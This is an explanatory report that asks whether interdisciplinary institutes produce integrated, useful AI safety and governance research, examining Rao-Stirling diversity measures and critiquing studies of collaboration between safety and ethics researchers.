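# Do interdisciplinary institutes produce useful research on AI safety and governance?

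## What interdisciplinary institutes are and what counts as integrated, useful research

An interdisciplinary research institute brings together people from several disciplines to study a subject that no single discipline covers. Universities have run such institutes for decades, on subjects from ecology to bioethics. Some now study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2023 several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI systems. In these institutes, computer scientists work with philosophers, lawyers, social scientists and security specialists. AI raises technical, legal and moral problems at once, which is the argument for combining these disciplines. It is not obvious that these people produce better research together than they would in their own departments, largely because it is hard to say what "better" means and what to compare the work with.

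### Why universities build centres outside their departments

In *Disciplines and Interdisciplinarity in Research Universities*, the sociologist Jerry Jacobs (2013) argues that a field is a discipline when university departments teach it, grant doctorates in it and hire people who hold those doctorates. Demography doesn't meet this definition. It has journals and associations but almost no departments, so demographers in the US mostly look for posts in sociology. AI safety is in much the same position. People who work on it usually need a job in a computer science or philosophy department, which will judge them as computer scientists or philosophers.

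The OECD's *Addressing societal challenges using transdisciplinary research* (2020) says that research systems normally organise training, peer review and promotion by discipline. The US National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) says that university rules on tenure, promotion and authorship appear to discourage people from joining collaborative teams.

Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore's *Interdisciplinary Faculty Hiring* traced 107,039 tenure-track academics in the US and found that 37 per cent work in a different field from that of their doctorate. Most of them moved to a neighbouring field, as when physics and astronomy departments hire each other's graduates. A one-standard-deviation increase in the distance between two fields' publications is associated with a 64 per cent drop in the rate of hiring between them. Those who changed fields also waited an average of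 1.8 years longer for a first tenure-track post. *Interdisciplinary* can also describe a person's research, and academics whose doctoral research was interdisciplinary seem to find it harder to get posts at top universities in their own discipline, according to *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (2025), which covers 32,977 academics hired between 2005 and 2018. Doctoral work in mathematics and computing, which supply most technical AI researchers, was the least interdisciplinary of any field.

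Problems in AI cross the lines between disciplines. Suppose a company wants to know whether it can safely release a model that writes code. A computer scientist can measure how often the model breaks into a test network. Whether that matters depends on what attackers can already do without the model, which a security specialist is more likely to know. Lawyers and economists would work out who should pay for any damage.

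Jacobs defends departments. By reserving posts for people with the right degree, a discipline protects its members enough for them to spend years on difficult techniques and speculative ideas. With some 28,000 peer-reviewed journals in existence when Jacobs counted, some specialisation is also unavoidable. Universities have compromised by keeping departments and adding centres, which are research units that cut across departments and whose members often keep a post in one. According to Jacobs, the 25 leading US research universities have on average more than 100 centres each, and most of these claim to be interdisciplinary in some way, so the label does little to distinguish one centre from another.

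### AI safety, AI ethics and AI governance

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. It draws mainly on computer science and mathematics, and also on security research, cognitive science and the philosophy of rational choice. AI ethics is the study of right and wrong in building and using AI, including unfair treatment, invasion of privacy and who is responsible for harm. Philosophers, lawyers and sociologists work on it, as do computer scientists who measure bias. AI governance is the study of the laws, standards and institutions that societies use to steer AI. It draws mostly on law, political science and economics, but its practitioners need enough computer science to know what a rule would require of a system.

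AI ethics, safety and governance overlap. A method for checking whether a hiring program treats applicants differently by race could count as ethics or safety research, and it becomes a matter of governance once a regulator requires it.

### Multidisciplinary, interdisciplinary and transdisciplinary research

In multidisciplinary research, researchers from several disciplines study the same subject, using their own discipline's methods and publishing separate papers. Interdisciplinary research combines concepts, methods or data from two or more disciplines in a single result. Transdisciplinary research is interdisciplinary work that non-researchers, such as officials, help to frame or carry out. An example from the OECD's 28 case studies is a centre at Arizona State University where hydrologists, economists, anthropologists and computer scientists have worked with local government on a desert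 city's water supply since 2004.

Not everyone uses these terms the same way. The National Academies complain that researchers and funders use them interchangeably, which leaves people with different expectations of the same project. Their own definition of transdisciplinary research requires a deeper merging of theories and methods but does not mention participants from outside academia. *Multidisciplinarity, interdisciplinarity and transdisciplinarity in health research, services, education and policy* (2006), a review of the health literature, places multidisciplinary, interdisciplinary and transdisciplinary work on one continuum and describes them as "additive", "interactive" and "holistic" respectively. The OECD's definition is more useful for AI because officials and company engineers often take part in the work, and an observer can check whether they did but can only guess how holistic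 a paper is. The continuum does not rank projects by merit, as the same review concludes that teamwork across disciplines suits complex problems but is not necessary in every project.

### A test of integration

A piece of research is integrated when it combines disciplines to reach a result that separate studies placed side by side could not give. Boix Mansilla (2006) reached a similar idea in *Interdisciplinary Work at the Frontier*, a study of 55 researchers, most of them at well-known interdisciplinary institutes. In that account, researchers intertwine disciplinary perspectives, rather than just juxtaposing them, to reach an understanding that one discipline alone would be unlikely to give. A working test of integration is whether the result still holds when one discipline's contribution is removed.

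Consider an edited volume on AI risk, with a lawyer's chapter on liability next to an engineer's chapter on testing. Tear out the lawyer's chapter and the engineer's reads exactly as before. The volume is multidisciplinary, however good the chapters are. (If the editor draws a conclusion in the introduction that depends on both chapters, then the introduction passes the test and the rest of the book still fails.)

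An experiment can test whether talking with a language model, the kind of software behind a chatbot, changes people's political opinions. The UK's AI Security Institute studies such effects under the heading of human influence. Political science supplies the question, the control group and the scale for measuring opinions, without which researchers couldn't tell whether the model changed anyone's opinion. Machine learning lets them enlarge the model or train it differently to find out what makes it persuasive. Neither field could produce the result alone, so the work is integrated.

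This test can wrongly count work as integrated. If the researchers simply bought access to a chatbot, as they might buy survey software, the experiment would still collapse without it, but computer science as a discipline would have contributed very little. Boix Mansilla's condition that the work must bring in each discipline's ways of thinking as well as its products helps here. A drug trial would also collapse without statistics, but nobody calls it interdisciplinary for that reason, because medicine adopted those methods long ago. The test therefore works best for contributions that the home field does not yet routinely make for itself.

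The test for integration also applies to the result, not the list of authors. Jacobs points out that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose work did much to found behavioural economics, were both psychologists. A funder who required applicants from different disciplines would have rejected them, even though behavioural economics would not exist without the psychology. Conversely, six authors from six departments sometimes write a paper that any one of those departments could have produced.

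Integration can take different forms. Some of Boix Mansilla's researchers carried one concept across fields, like the political scientist John Padgett, who modelled the social networks of Renaissance Florence on networks of chemical reactions. Others combined several disciplines to explain one phenomenon fully, such as variation among human beings. A more pragmatic group began with a product that had to work, chose whatever disciplines it needed, and judged the research by whether the product worked. Much research on AI risk looks pragmatic in this sense, since evaluators want a procedure that detects dangerous models and will borrow from any field to get one.

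### What "useful" can mean

That standard is difficult to apply because "useful" covers three outcomes that can occur separately. Other researchers may build on the work, developers may change a system because of it, or officials may make different decisions because of it. Citations give a rough measure of use by other researchers. Showing that developers or officials used the work requires documentary evidence. The term *uptake* is best reserved for a documented change in what a developer, regulator or legislature does or believes that can be traced to a piece of research.

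Synthesis centres in ecology are a well-studied case. At these centres, small groups of scientists and practitioners meet for several days at a time to combine existing data and ideas. Hackett, Leahey and colleagues (2021), in *Do synthesis centers synthesize?*, compared 1,526 papers from two such centres with nearly 400,000 others and found that the centres' papers were cited about twice as often (82.7 times against 42.9 on average). Working groups at one of the centres also helped to develop marine protected areas off California and informed the US Congress about the decline of honeybees. The protected areas are a good candidate for uptake, and a stronger one than the honeybee work, because a legislature can receive information without changing what it does.

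Work can be very useful while staying inside one discipline. Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for analyzing the time until an event, such as a death or a breakdown. Jacobs notes that demographers, cancer researchers and engineers all use it extensively. A security engineer who finds a way around a chatbot's safeguards and reports it to the developer has also done something useful without leaving computer science.

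Integrated work can also be useless. Suppose a lawyer and a computer scientist devise a score for how well a model's explanations of its decisions would satisfy a court. Neither could have done it alone, so the work is integrated. But if no court accepts the score, no developer computes it and no researcher cites it, it is not useful in any of the three senses. Hackett and colleagues' data suggest that this concern is not just theoretical. After they adjusted for team size and similar factors, papers that covered more diverse topics had fewer citations. Diversity of topics is not the same as integration, and citations capture only part of usefulness, but this result does not support treating breadth as a sign of usefulness.

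### Selection effects and counterfactuals

The doubled citation count is weaker evidence for centres than it looks, because the working groups had to compete for their places by submitting proposals to a scientific advisory board. This could produce a selection effect, which is a difference that exists because a centre attracts certain people rather than because it changes them. For example, if a centre admits researchers who already publish six papers a year, in a university where the average is four, its members could publish 50 per cent more than their colleagues even if the centre did nothing for them.

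Statistical adjustment removes part of the problem. Hackett and colleagues adjusted for the numbers of authors, institutions and references, the journal's influence and the topic, and still estimated that the centres' papers received about two-thirds more citations. But none of these variables measures how promising the idea was when the board chose it, or how able its proposers were. The centre may well have helped, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

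Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore compared the topics of papers that academics wrote before and after joining a department outside their doctoral field, as when someone with a doctorate in physics joins a biology department. They found that 77.5 per cent had not changed subject. The largest group, 42.9 per cent, were writing on their new department's topics before it hired them, and another 34.5 per cent continued with their old field's topics. Only 20 per cent showed signs of a real change. A centre's membership list likewise doesn't show whether joining changed what its members study, since a philosopher there who writes about machine learning may have been hired because they already did.

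How much an institute contributes depends on what people would have produced or decided without it. Suppose a government institute finds a flaw in a model in March and the developer repairs it. If the developer's own testers would have found the flaw in April, the institute brought the repair forward by a month. That month is worth a lot if the model was due for release in March, and perhaps nothing if it was due in June. If nobody else would have found the flaw, the institute can take credit for the whole repair.

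Researchers can't observe what would have happened without a centre, so they rely on indirect evidence. They can compare the same person's work before and after joining, which controls for lasting differences in ability but still misleads if people tend to join just as their careers are improving. Comparing members with applicants who narrowly missed a place is better, where records of those applicants exist. For influence on officials, the best available method is often to trace carefully who knew what, and when.

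### University centres and government institutes

Two kinds of institute matter most for AI risk. University centres, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2005–2024), employ academics and their students and rely largely on grants and gifts. Their researchers usually work with models that anyone can use or download, unless a developer gives them more access. They can generally publish what they like, although those who want a university career have good reason to write what departments reward.

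A government AI institute is a state body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. By its own account, it has £66 million a year, priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, and access to leading models before their release. Few university centres could get similar resources. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that the government would invest an additional £120 million in the institute.

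The Institute is also much closer to decision-makers. The AI Security Institute's August 2026 recruitment notice, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, advertises "direct lines" to the Prime Minister's office. That November, its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Such access makes influence easier, but it does not show that the Institute has changed any decisions.

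Access of this kind probably limits what researchers can publish. People who test an unreleased model see things that its developer wants to keep secret, and the Institute says its privileged view of companies' methods comes from close collaboration with them. Some findings are also dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to make a model assist in a cyberattack. Counting published papers will therefore tend to make the university centres look better, and counting meetings with ministers would do the same for the government institute, but neither count would show whose research was better.

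## Measuring integration, and the gap between AI safety and AI ethics researchers

Applying the removal test requires reading each paper closely, which is feasible for one small centre but not for a field that publishes thousands of papers a year. People who study science therefore use cruder measures, such as which fields a paper cites or who writes papers with whom. Large studies of AI research mostly examine co-authors and topics. They suggest that AI safety researchers seldom collaborate with AI ethics researchers, although the most striking figure for this divide is weaker evidence than it looks.

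### Variety, evenness and disparity

A paper's references give some idea of which fields its authors drew on. Hackett and colleagues divide diversity into three parts: variety (the number of different fields or topics), evenness (how equal their shares are), and disparity (how much they differ from one another).

The diversity of a paper's references has three parts: variety (the number of fields cited), evenness (how equally the references are divided among them) and disparity (how different the fields are). *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals* (2018) credits a 2007 paper by Stirling with the argument that each part is necessary and none is sufficient. A paper on AI and elections with 39 references to machine learning and one to political science has a variety of two but hardly any evenness. With 20 references to each field, it would be perfectly even. If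 the 20 political science references were to statistics instead, variety and evenness would stay the same, but disparity would fall, because statisticians and machine learning researchers share many methods.

### Rao-Stirling diversity

Rao-Stirling diversity puts the three parts into one number. Rao published the formula in 1982, and Stirling later proposed it as a measure of diversity in science and technology:

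D = Σ dᵢⱼ × pᵢ × pⱼ

Here pᵢ is field i's share of the references, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between fields i and j, from 0 for identical fields to 1 for fields with nothing in common. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different fields, so it counts the pair machine learning and security twice, once in each order. D is also the average distance between the fields of two references picked at random, if you put the first back before picking the second.

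The distances between fields come from citation data. *Analysing Institutions Interdisciplinarity by Extensive Use of Rao-Stirling Diversity Index* (Cassi, Champeimont and colleagues, 2017) compares the fields that each field cites across a whole database. Two fields are close if their papers cite mostly the same fields in similar proportions.

Suppose machine learning is at a distance of 0.2 from security and 0.9 from political science (both figures are invented). A paper that divides its references equally between machine learning and security scores 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10. The same formula gives the other rows.

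| References | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Half machine learning, half security | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Half machine learning, half political science | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 90 per cent machine learning, 10 per cent political science | 0.9 | 0.162 |

Adding a field doesn't always raise the score. Suppose a paper cites machine learning, security and political science equally, and security is 0.8 from political science. It scores 0.42, slightly less than the paper that cites only machine learning and political science. Adding security increases variety but lowers the average distance, because a third of the references now go to a field close to machine learning. *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018) makes the related objection that the formula uses only distances and shares, and the shares mix variety with evenness. Two papers can therefore get the same score for different reasons. One remedy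 is to report variety, evenness and distance separately alongside the score, as *Interdisciplinarity and research on local issues* (2013) does.

A single article's score is too noisy to rely on, according to the same study, so averages over many papers are safer. In a paper with ten references, all to machine learning, replacing one with a reference to political science raises the score from 0 to 0.162.

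### Telling a mixed centre from parallel silos

A centre could publish twenty papers, ten citing only machine learning and ten citing only political science. If an evaluator pools all the references, half are to each field and the centre scores 0.45, which looks impressive. But each paper scores 0 because none cites both fields, so the average is also 0.

At another centre, all twenty papers divide their references equally between the two fields. Its pooled score and its average are both 0.45. Parallel silos show up as a difference between the pooled score and the average, which is 0.45 at the first centre and 0 at this one. In this report's terms, a large difference suggests multidisciplinary work, and a high average is at least consistent with interdisciplinary work.

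Cassi and colleagues used this method on neuroscience papers that eight French universities published between 2008 and 2012, and compared each university with the world average. Paris 5's pooled score was about 0.010 above the world average, but its average paper was no more diverse than the world's, so the whole surplus came from differences between papers. Nantes's pooled score was 0.061 above the world average, and nearly half of that surplus (0.028) came from individual papers being more diverse. Pooled scores alone would show that both universities had broad neuroscience research, but not that only Nantes had unusually broad papers.

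### What reference lists leave out

A paper can cite work from many fields without combining their ideas. An engineer can cite five political scientists in an opening paragraph about why elections matter and then never use their work. Those citations raise the paper's Rao-Stirling score, but the paper fails the removal test because deleting that paragraph would not change the result.

A mixed team does not guarantee a varied reference list either. *The role of interdisciplinary research team in the impact of health apps*, a review of studies in medicine and computer science, found that 67.9 per cent of papers had authors from departments or institutions in at least two areas. Their reference lists had an average Rao-Stirling diversity of only 0.07. The reviewers concluded that these teams were not using each member's specialist knowledge. That is plausible, but the score could also be low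 because most papers on health apps appear in journals that the database files under the same few headings.

A paper's score also depends on how broad the database's categories are. If the database groups machine learning and security under computer science, the paper that scored 0.10 above scores 0. Cassi and colleagues show that merging two fields can change a score by at most d × (p₁p₂ + the larger of p₁ and p₂), which is small when the fields are close. In this example the limit is 0.15, and the score falls by 0.10. Cassi and colleagues conclude that the choice of distances matters more than the choice of categories.

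For AI research, though, the categories could hide much of the borrowing between fields. Much work on fairness draws on law and sociology but appears at computer science conferences. A database that classifies papers by where they appeared would count a reference list of twenty such papers as pure computer science, even if the author who cited them had learned a good deal of legal theory from them. Databases also cover some fields better than others. Cassi and colleagues therefore recommend comparing institutions within one field of research, which would rule out a simple ranking of a philosophy-heavy centre against a machine learning group. Hackett and colleagues avoided some of these problems by measuring the topics in titles, abstracts and keywords instead of references.

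### How Roytburg and Miller mapped safety and ethics

The largest study of collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). It uses co-authorship rather than references to measure homophily, which is the share of links in a network that join members of the same group.

They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine were general conferences on machine learning or language processing, two specialised in ethics and one in secure and trustworthy machine learning. They drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". About 11,800 papers contained at least one of these keywords.

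Keywords alone worked poorly. In a trial on 225 papers that the researchers had sorted by hand, the safety list matched 91 per cent of safety papers and the ethics list matched 80 per cent of ethics papers. But the safety list also matched 41 per cent of the papers it should have excluded, and the ethics list matched 56 per cent. Roytburg and Miller therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge from each title and abstract whether the paper's main contribution was to safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with 109 and the other with 113, which suggests that the filter worked reasonably well.

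Roytburg and Miller then scored each remaining paper on its mix of keywords. They classed 44.6 per cent as pure safety (only safety keywords), 45.9 per cent as pure ethics (only ethics keywords) and 9.5 per cent as mixed. They scored authors in the same way, based on their papers. To build the co-authorship network, they kept the 4,564 people with at least two papers and linked any two who had written together.

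Homophily in this network was 83.1 per cent. Among safety researchers, 73.5 per cent of links were to other safety researchers, and among ethics researchers, 68.2 per cent were to other ethics researchers. If people had chosen co-authors at random, about 51 per cent of links would have been between researchers in the same group.

Roytburg and Miller also looked at who connects the two sides. If Ana has written with Ben and Ben has written with Chloe, there is a path of two links from Ana to Chloe. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. (The paper's abstract says that 5 per cent of *papers* account for over 85 per cent of bridging connections, but the underlying figures are for authors.)

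Any network with a few very prolific people will have hubs, so these figures need a baseline. Roytburg and Miller used two null models, which are artificial networks that show what would happen by chance. In one, they kept all the links and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among authors. In the other, they rewired the links at random but kept each author's number of links the same.

| Share of shortest safety–ethics paths through | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
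|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected 1 per cent of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Best-connected 5 per cent | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Best-connected 1 per cent, after removing 100 authors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Best-connected 5 per cent, after removing 100 authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |

The differences from the null models are statistically significant at the start, but 88.1 per cent is only slightly higher than 86.4. Most of the concentration would exist even if the safety and ethics labels were meaningless.

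Roytburg and Miller then removed the best-connected authors to see how much the network depended on them. Homophily rose from 83.1 per cent to 85.8 per cent without the top 100 authors and to 90.7 per cent without the top 400, so the best-connected authors had more than their share of links between safety and ethics. This is evidence that a few people provide many of the links between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller also call the network extremely fragile, because the share of paths through the top 1 per cent dropped to zero once 100 authors were removed. That result is weaker evidence, because the share dropped to zero in both null models as well. The top 5 per cent also still carried 81.8 per cent of the paths, so paths between safety and ethics clearly still existed.

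Measures of distance also show a modest gap. In 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, the two researchers could reach each other within five links, against 21.5 per cent when labels were assigned at random. But the figure for pairs of two ethics researchers was only 15.0 per cent. Ethics researchers seem to work in scattered groups that are no closer to one another than to safety researchers.

### How far to trust the 83 per cent

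Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 2,328 (51 per cent) were mixed. It is odd that 83 per cent of links stay within one group when half the authors belong to neither. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they counted mixed authors, but a reader can make a good guess from their percentages.

If there are 100 links between safety and ethics researchers, and 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' links stay within safety, there must be about 277 safety–safety links. The same reasoning gives about 214 ethics–ethics links. That puts 491 of 591 links within a group, or 83.1 per cent, which is exactly the published figure. The calculation leaves no room for links to a third group of mixed authors. It also matches the published figures for the networks with authors removed, so the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

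Roytburg and Miller most likely assigned each mixed author to whichever side more of that author's work was on. They can't have left mixed authors out, because homophily would then have been 100 per cent. Authors count as purely safety or purely ethics only if all their papers are on that side, so a purely safety author and a purely ethics author can't have written a paper in this collection together.

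That changes what the figure means. Suppose two people who each have three safety papers and two ethics papers write together about whether a safety filter is fair. Both lean towards safety, so their link counts as safety–safety, even though this is the kind of work the study found to be rare. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which can't be right if half of the authors had written both kinds of paper.

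On the other hand, somebody with twenty papers on jailbreaking would count as a mixed author if just one of them mentioned misinformation. The safety keywords even include "testing" and "validation", which could appear in almost any paper on fairness. People who publish more have more chances to use a keyword from the other field, which probably helps explain why 51 per cent of repeat authors were mixed but only 18 per cent of all authors. So the true share of people who work seriously on both subjects is probably well below half, and the divide may be real even though the 83 per cent figure doesn't measure it well.

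A deeper problem is that the same papers determine both the researchers' labels and the links between them. If three people write two safety papers together and nothing else, all three count as safety researchers, and all three links between them automatically count as homophily. Shuffling the labels removes this built-in agreement, so the real network was almost bound to look more divided than the shuffled one. A fairer test would label people by something independent of their joint papers, such as the subject of their doctorate.

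Such labels would also be more relevant to the question of interdisciplinary research, because safety and ethics are subjects, not disciplines. The study records a link within ethics when a philosopher and a computer scientist write about fairness, but it may record a bridge between safety and ethics when two computer scientists write about fairness and robustness. An institute could therefore have many collaborations between disciplines and still have a homophily of 100 per cent.

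The fields looked less divided in another network that Roytburg and Miller built, in which two papers are linked if they share an author. Homophily there was 71.2 per cent overall but only 46.5 per cent for safety papers, so a link from a safety paper was slightly more likely to lead to an ethics paper than to another safety paper. Roytburg and Miller attribute this to a small number of bridging authors who each connect many papers.

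The study omits some of the most relevant work. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, partly because they have not passed peer review and partly to avoid counting papers twice, but much AI safety research appears only as preprints or company reports. They also left out law reviews and policy journals, so they captured AI governance research only when technical and ethics conferences published it, and they classified it as ethics based on their keyword list. Because they did not identify institutes, their results don't show whether the bridging authors mostly belong to interdisciplinary centres or have never worked in one.

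*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) overstates Roytburg and Miller's result by citing it as evidence that safety and ethics researchers mostly cite their own side. Roytburg and Miller chose not to study citations, and warn that people who never write together can still read and use each other's work.

### What counts as safety

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, also used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same six years. Their results are a useful check on Roytburg and Miller's because the two studies had 4,317 papers in common. Among these, Silva and Oduro's model gave the ethics label to 81.1 per cent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, but gave the safety label to only 27.3 per cent of those they called safety. It put most of the remaining safety papers in general machine learning or in a separate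 class for reliability and explanation.

The disagreement is about how to define *safety*. Silva and Oduro used the word only for work on highly capable systems, including their misuse, loss of control over them and catastrophic risk. Roytburg and Miller also counted general robustness, such as whether an image classifier works on unfamiliar pictures. Both uses are common, but the broader one means that many of the "safety researchers" in the homophily figure are engineers who make ordinary systems more reliable. The gap between them and ethicists may differ from the gap between ethicists and people who worry about catastrophe.

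Even on the narrow definition, safety's share of papers grew from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, when it overtook that of ethics. The two kinds of paper often appear at the same conferences. About two-thirds of ethics papers and 97 per cent of safety papers were at general machine learning and language processing conferences. Only 63 of 2,182 safety papers were at the three ethics conferences.

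Safety and ethics researchers also rely on different evidence. In Silva and Oduro's data, 94 per cent of safety papers used automated metrics, against 69 per cent of ethics papers. Studies of people made up 1.1 per cent of safety papers and 10.5 per cent of ethics papers. Only 28 safety papers were mainly about governance or policy. These figures partly reflect where Silva and Oduro looked, because people who test models for dangerous capabilities often publish outside conferences. But an interdisciplinary institute that studied how people use and misuse models would fill a gap in the conference literature.

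Silva and Oduro mainly argue that the field leaves harm to Black people out of its idea of safety. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that these counts are low partly because the classification put most work on social bias under ethics. A separate check on the wording of abstracts avoids that problem. Of 254 papers about race, only three described the harm in the language of safety. Yet several of the others found that toxicity filters and alignment training, which are meant to make models safer, harm speakers of African American English. A team building such a filter would need to know this, but could easily miss it by reading only work labelled as safety.

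### Papers that address both fields

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied the content of papers rather than their authorship. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, including preprints from a list of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They then used a language model to score the full text of nearly all of them from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement is how directly a paper discusses the other field, and integration is how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. A 4 for integration required a joint problem definition, method or proposal that served both fields.

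They classed 95.4 per cent of papers as disengaged. Only 59 papers bridged the two fields, while 72 acknowledged the other field but kept their own agenda and 32 attacked it. Ethics papers were more likely to attack the other field, and safety papers were more likely to bridge the two.

It is hard to know how worrying 95.4 per cent is without a comparison. Most papers in any specialised field never mention neighbouring fields, and an engineer working on mislabelled training data has little reason to discuss police surveillance. The choice of papers may also exaggerate the gap, because all the ethics papers came from specialist conferences. Silva and Oduro found much more work on governance and accountability there than at the big machine learning conferences, where nearly half of ethics papers were about privacy. Still, 59 papers is very few for two groups of researchers who both say they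 want AI to be safe for people.

The two fields' subjects overlap more than this suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both work on explanations of AI decisions, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data and malicious use, but approach them differently. On explanations, ethics researchers tend to ask whether someone who was refused a loan can understand why and do something about it, while safety researchers study a model's internal workings to monitor and control it. The wording of the two fields' papers has also become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that this could be partly because researchers use the same AI tools to write.

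*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed work, likewise found that safety research covers a wide range of risks throughout a system's life and is not mainly about human extinction. This makes the field look broader and closer to ethicists' concerns than its reputation suggests. But peer-reviewed work probably underrepresents the most speculative arguments, which often appear on forums and in preprints. The review recommends including such sources in future.

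### Whether the gap is a problem

Roytburg and Miller trace the divide to two complaints. Some ethics researchers say that talk of unlikely catastrophes takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. The engineering side complains that demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a system. Roytburg and Miller think the two fields need each other, and suggest joint tests in which a model must resist jailbreaking while also treating different groups fairly. Such a test would be integrated in the sense used here, because neither field's part alone would show whether making a model harder to abuse also made it less fair.

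Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also favour working on shared problems, but they are more cautious about merging the communities. Separate groups can pursue independent lines of research without diluting them, and may catch mistakes that a single community would share. But each group may also reinvent what the other already knows, and problems that fall between them get neglected. This seems right, and it suggests that an institute should choose problems where one side's results are wrong or incomplete without the other's, such as the fairness of safety filters, rather than aim for the lowest possible homophily.

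### Mapping disciplines instead of topics

Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, come closer to measuring disciplines. They took 101,919 AI papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2014 and 2024 and inferred each author's discipline from their earlier publications. They assigned an author one broad area if at least 90 per cent of the author's papers were in it, and two areas otherwise. They then used a classifier to find sentences about ethical values or social problems in each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion.

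Teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars (but no natural scientists) devoted 20.9 per cent of those sentences to such concerns, against 7.8 per cent for teams of computer scientists alone. The difference held after adjustment for year, subfield, team size and length. But the computer scientists' share of all such sentences rose from 49.0 per cent in 2014 to 71.2 per cent in 2024, while the share from teams with social scientists or humanities scholars fell from 25.7 per cent to 3.8 per cent. Computer scientists working without collaborators from other fields now write most of the technical literature on AI's social effects.

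Whether that is bad depends on the quality of the work, which the study did not measure. Computer scientists may have learned enough social science to work alone, as medical researchers learned statistics. Markus and colleagues suggest that the growth of computational social science, which combines the two fields, is part of the explanation. Or computer scientists may be repeating mistakes that a sociologist would have spotted. The higher figure for mixed teams doesn't settle the question either, because people who already care about social questions are more likely to invite a social scientist to join them. A paper can also mention social problems throughout its introduction without using any social science.

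Results may differ for journals, where many lawyers and social scientists publish. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) mapped governance research in the Web of Science, a large database of academic journals. It found that the literature was fairly small compared with AI research as a whole, but that interest was growing across disciplines and multidisciplinary journals made a notable contribution. However, a journal can publish separate articles by lawyers and engineers without publishing any work that integrates their fields.

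*What holds AI safety together?*, by a group of social science doctoral students, is one of the very few of these maps that show institutions. It traces co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Universities were the most central, and the leading AI companies were surprisingly insular despite publishing a lot. A small group of researchers with several affiliations, many of whom had moved between universities and industry, held the network together. This is only a hint, because the sample is small and the students asked readers to help check it, but it suggests that an institute might contribute most by giving such people a base. Co-authorship can't show whether they combined their disciplines there. Comparing the average diversity of each institute's papers with their pooled diversity would be a first step toward finding out, but none of these studies has done it.

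## What joining a centre changes in a researcher's work

Researchers who belong to interdisciplinary centres tend to publish more than their colleagues, but much of that difference exists before they join. The studies that track researchers as they join centres come from engineering, medicine, ecology and similar fields, not from AI. These studies suggest that centres can change whom members work with, and that funding can raise their output. There is much less evidence that joining a centre makes it easier to combine disciplines.

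### The cost of combining distant fields

The largest study of this drawback is *Prominent but Less Productive* (Leahey, Beckman and Stanko, 2017), which covers almost 900 scientists and their 32,000 articles. Each scientist belonged to one of 52 US university centres whose research is partly funded by industry. About 80 per cent worked in science or engineering, and the rest in mathematics, computing or the social sciences.

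Leahey and colleagues gave each article a Rao-Stirling score based on its references, then averaged the scores for each scientist. The average scientist scored 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.10. In their 2015 draft, scientists who scored 0.1 higher published 7.7 per cent fewer articles over their careers and had 6.9 per cent more citations, after adjustment for age, gender, field, journals and the standing of their universities. *The Perks and Perils of Interdisciplinary Research* (Leahey, 2018) gives the figures from the published version as 9.6 per cent fewer articles and 6.2 per cent more citations.

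The draft's 6.9 per cent citation gain compares scientists with the same number of articles, but a scientist who scores 0.1 higher also has 7.7 per cent fewer articles. In the draft, 1 per cent fewer articles goes with about 1.27 per cent fewer citations in total, so the drop in articles goes with nearly 10 per cent fewer citations, which more than cancels the gain. Overall, the higher-scoring scientist has about 3 per cent fewer citations. The published figures probably also imply fewer citations overall, since the loss of articles is larger and the citation gain smaller than in the draft.

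Citation counts also vary more among interdisciplinary articles. Leahey and colleagues divided articles at the median interdisciplinarity score and looked at the 647 scientists who had at least two articles in each half. The standard deviation of citations averaged 30.4 for a scientist's more interdisciplinary articles and 24.2 for the others. If a funder judges a small centre on its first few papers, the centre could therefore look very good or very bad largely by luck.

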